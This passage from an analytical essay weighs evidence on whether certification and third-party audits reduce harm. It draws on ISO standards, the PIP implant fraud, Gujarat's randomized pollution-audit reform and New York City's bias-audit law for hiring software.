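ISO 9001, the quality standard, seems to do less for safety. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, found that injury rates fell slightly at companies that adopted it, but the total cost of injuries did not. In a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies, they also found that adopters were far more likely to survive, and that surviving adopters' sales, employment and average pay grew faster.

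A standard may mainly improve what it tells people to manage. If so, because ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company choose many of its own objectives, it may do little for issues the company leaves out.

### Certified but unchanged

Companies can also get a certificate for their reputation and then neglect the procedures behind it, which management researchers call decoupling. Among facilities certified to ISO 14001, the environmental standard, those that thoroughly implemented the requirements had better environmental performance than uncertified facilities. Those that implemented them poorly were no better, and neither were certified facilities as a whole. The thorough facilities may have had better managers to begin with. Either way, a customer who saw only the certificate couldn't have told which facilities had implemented the standard thoroughly.

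The gap between certification and practice was far more dangerous at Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification body, had approved PIP's quality system under EU law on medical devices, so PIP could put the CE mark on its products. PIP saved money by filling most of its implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then about 300,000 women worldwide had the implants. A French court later sent the company's founder to prison for fraud.

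TÜV Rheinland had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before the auditors arrived. The auditors never inspected the company's business records or had the implants tested. If they had compared PIP's purchases of the approved gel with its implant sales, they might have noticed that it was buying much too little. But in 2017 the EU Court of Justice ruled that certification bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, although they had to act on signs that a device might break the rules. EU law has since made unannounced audits of medical device manufacturers compulsory at least once every five years.

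Few companies commit deliberate fraud on this scale, but an auditor of AI management systems faces a similar difficulty because she works from samples of records and interviews. If the screening company ran its fairness test five times and filed only the best result, she would probably never find out.

### Who pays the auditor

Auditors have a reason to be lenient when the company they audit pays them. The Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly environmental audits of its more polluting factories since 1996. Under the scheme's rules, the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants chose and paid their auditors, often at prices below the cost of taking the pollution readings, so some auditors presumably skipped some of the readings.

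Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 plants. For a random half of them, the researchers changed four things:

- Each plant had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
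- There was a 20% chance that an independent agency would repeat the auditor's readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old arrangement, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29% of audits, and many of the false readings were just below it. The reform cut such reports by 23 percentage points, or 80%. It also reduced pollution, which was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group when the researchers measured every plant about six months after the last audit. For a typical plant that is a modest change, roughly a move from the middle to 42nd in a ranking of 100 plants from cleanest to dirtiest, but the dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction.

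The experiment measured both records and harm. It is stronger evidence than the studies of certificates because plants were assigned to the reform at random, not by their managers' choice. Duflo and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of the four changes, although they have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

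Gujarat's pollution audits differ from AI audits in two important ways. Gujarat's regulator already punished serious polluters, and could even close a plant, so managers had good reason to worry about an accurate reading. Without that threat, the reform might have produced accurate reports but no drop in pollution. Another team can also fairly easily return to a chimney and measure the same pollutant, but to repeat a fairness test, a second auditor needs the applicants' data, the same version of the software and the same definition of "qualified".

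### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If the software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.8.

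US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. The screening company's 90% rule is a stricter version. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5, keep using the tool and still comply with this law.

About five months after the law took effect, 155 students posing as job seekers searched for the required documents at 391 employers. Wright and colleagues (2024) report in *Null Compliance* that the students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. When outsiders find no audit, they can't tell whether the employer broke the law or didn't need one, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions, so two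 employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Employers largely decide for themselves whether their use of a tool meets these conditions.

Employers also have a financial reason to publish nothing. One violation can bring fines of up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but a lawsuit based on a damning audit could cost much more. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the researchers suspect that employers post favourable audits and withhold the others.

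Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours searching for public audits and found 116 published up to early November 2024, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather than between women and men, so the screening company's test would have missed them.

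In the earlier sample, 96% of the ratios were above 0.8. Many of the audits could still have included a low ratio, because the 13 different reports in that sample contained 386 ratios.

The calculations were often unreliable. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing. Suppose the software advances half the men and 40 of the 100 known women, a ratio of 0.8, but another 50 applicants haven't stated their sex. If those 50 are all rejected women, the women's rate falls to 40 out of 150 and the ratio to about 0.53. If they are all women who advanced, the ratio is 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues tested the effect of missing data in the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. That case is unlikely, since the missing people wouldn't all belong to one group. If they resembled the other applicants, the figure was 28%.

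Other audits had little connection with real hiring. The law allows test data when an employer has too little of its own, and one audit used scores from a random number generator. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers, and some employers appeared to have posted the same results for the same vendor's tools. A job seeker couldn't tell from those results how the software treated a particular company's applicants.

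Even the yearly schedule was hard to confirm, as the researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

None of this shows whether employers changed their decisions. An employer might have seen a bad ratio, dropped the tool and published nothing, in which case the law would have worked without any outsider knowing. Neither study measured harm. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot know whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor.

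### How the city enforced it

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law, mostly by waiting for complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

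The state auditors also tested the complaints system by calling the city's hotline. Three quarters of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law, as Timko and Schmidt recount in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department had taken the lack of complaints as reassuring when it should have suspected that the hotline was not passing them on.

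The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer review of audits. But it declined to set up a process for finding unreported violations, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had found. Wright and colleagues had blamed the law for giving the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that the department had this power and rarely used it.

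Timko and Schmidt expect stricter enforcement, which would be good for business at DCI, the consultancy they write for. DCI sells these audits and produced about a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, takes a similar view. It describes a new commissioner with a larger budget, more staff and an interest in algorithmic decisions, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. If employers that had published nothing start posting audits, researchers will learn something about how many were ignoring the law before.

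### Evidence from developers

Research inside technology companies is older and mostly about what people think would help. In 2020 Madaio and colleagues published their work with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies on a fairness checklist for AI teams. Practitioners described fairness work as haphazard and dependent on individuals who pushed for it. They hoped a checklist would give those people some formal backing, but worried that teams would just tick the boxes if it didn't fit their normal work. The researchers did not test whether teams with the checklist built fairer products. The experiment on the ACM's code of ethics measured only hypothetical choices, and the scores for AI companies' White House commitments mostly measured disclosure.

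A study like the one on OHSAS 18001 would be difficult for ISO/IEC 42001. The standard dates from December 2023, so companies have had little time to change and researchers even less to observe them. That study also relied on government injury figures for individual workplaces, and governments don't collect figures on wrongful rejections by hiring software. NIST's framework is even harder to study because it has no certificate, so researchers would first have to establish which organisations really use it. For now, the expectation that either document reduces harm rests mostly on analogy with other industries.

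Without waiting for governments, researchers could send matched fictional applications to employers whose vendors have ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and to employers whose vendors don't, then repeat the study a few years later. If women with career breaks got more interviews at the employers with certified vendors, and the gap between the groups had grown since certification, that would be evidence about harm. The study would be slow and expensive, and some employers would object to reading fake applications.

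### When compliance replaces concern

Ethics washing means using principles, committees or certificates to look responsible while avoiding real change or regulation. Safetywashing is the equivalent for safety, and it includes presenting ordinary technical progress as progress on safety. For example, a developer might advertise as a safety achievement that its new model makes fewer factual mistakes, even though any more capable model would make fewer.

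Both terms suggest an intention to mislead. Compliance can also crowd out ethical concern among people who mean well, in at least three ways.

People can aim to meet a measure without improving what it is meant to track. In Gujarat, auditors' false readings clustered just below the legal limit. In hiring, Wright and colleagues point out that employers and developers have a strong incentive to aim for the four-fifths threshold. Suppose the screening company's engineers need to raise the women's ratio before a release. They could add some women to the bottom of each shortlist, where the recruiter rarely looks. The ratio would rise, but no additional woman would get an interview. The engineers might not realise this, because they see the shortlists but not the interviews.

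People can also start to act as if completing the paperwork fulfils their responsibility. When the manager told the tester that the software had passed, he had stopped asking whether it was fair. The problem grows when several organisations are involved. Under Local Law 144, the employer has to arrange the audit, but usually a vendor built the tool and holds the data. The employer could truthfully say that it trusted the audit, the auditor that she only calculated the ratios, and the vendor that it never decided whom to hire.

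People may assume that what is legal is also ethical. Gerchick and colleagues quote early news reports saying that New York's law on hiring software made companies prove that their software "isn't sexist or racist", although the law set no limit on bias. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the audits needn't cover age or disability. In 2023 an employer settled a US government case over software that had automatically rejected older applicants. Such software could still get excellent audit results for race and sex.

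No one knows how common such displacement is among AI developers. Examples of people using a procedure as an excuse to ignore a problem are easy to find, but it is much harder to count how many of them would have ignored it anyway.

### Insincere promises can still bind

A defender of standards can reply that motives matter less than critics think. Staff, auditors and journalists can compare a company's conduct with its published policy, even if the company published it only to impress clients. A watchdog did this when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex.

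The Gujarat experiment supports this reply better than anything from the AI industry does. Auditors who worked for both kinds of plant at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants where someone other than the plant paid them and might repeat their readings, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. It also didn't require plant managers to care more about clean air.

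But the reply works only if somebody checks. Gujarat's auditors also faced written rules and severe penalties before the reform, and many still filed false readings. An insincere company will also try to write promises too vague to break. Critics of ethics washing would therefore do better to ask for specific, checkable promises than to speculate about executives' sincerity.

### When standards seem to work

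The Gujarat reform combined several conditions that AI audits mostly lack. The table compares it with Local Law 144 and with certification to ISO/IEC 42001.

| | Gujarat reform | Local Law 144 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Random assignment | The employer | The company |
| Who pays | A central fund | The employer | The company |
| Repeat checks | Unannounced, with a 20% chance | None required | Yearly audits, normally arranged in advance |
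| Limit on harm | Legal pollution limits | None | The company's own criteria |
| Who sees the results | The regulator | The public, if it can find them | The company; clients usually see only the certificate |
| Penalty | Fines or closure | Up to $1,500 per violation per day, with little enforcement | Loss of the certificate |

The evidence is strongest for independent auditors and unannounced checks, although Duflo and colleagues tested them only in combination with other measures. The PIP case also supports unannounced checks, since auditors who always gave notice missed a fraud that lasted for years.

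Penalties matter too, but mainly if companies expect to pay them. An employer that reads about misdirected phone calls and one violation found among 32 companies will not be very afraid of New York's fines, even though the amounts look substantial.

The case for publishing results is more mixed. Because New York's employers had to publish, Gerchick and colleagues could discover the missing data and the random scores, and the Comptroller's staff could check the department's work. But the risk of lawsuits probably discouraged some employers from publishing, or even from testing. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by making employers send every audit to the regulator, as Gujarat's plants do, and by publishing all the audits in one place, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. They could also stop employers from deciding for themselves whether the law applies.

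A standard also needs to define what it is meant to improve. The certificate with the best evidence behind it covers workplace safety, where people broadly agree about what an injury is. For hiring software, someone has to choose which groups to compare and how large a gap between them to allow. Without those choices, even an independent auditor making unannounced checks could accurately confirm that the screening company had met a useless target.

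In an AI version of the Gujarat scheme, developers would pay a fee into a fund, an accreditation body would assign the auditors, and a second team would rerun a random fifth of the tests. Developers would object, reasonably, to giving strangers access to their models and applicants' data, because each additional auditor is another possible source of leaks. There may also be too few auditors who understand the most advanced systems, so a randomly assigned one could be independent but lack the necessary expertise. The fee would have to be high enough to cover a proper audit. In Gujarat, plants could buy an audit for about $200 to $300, which was often less than the cost of doing one.
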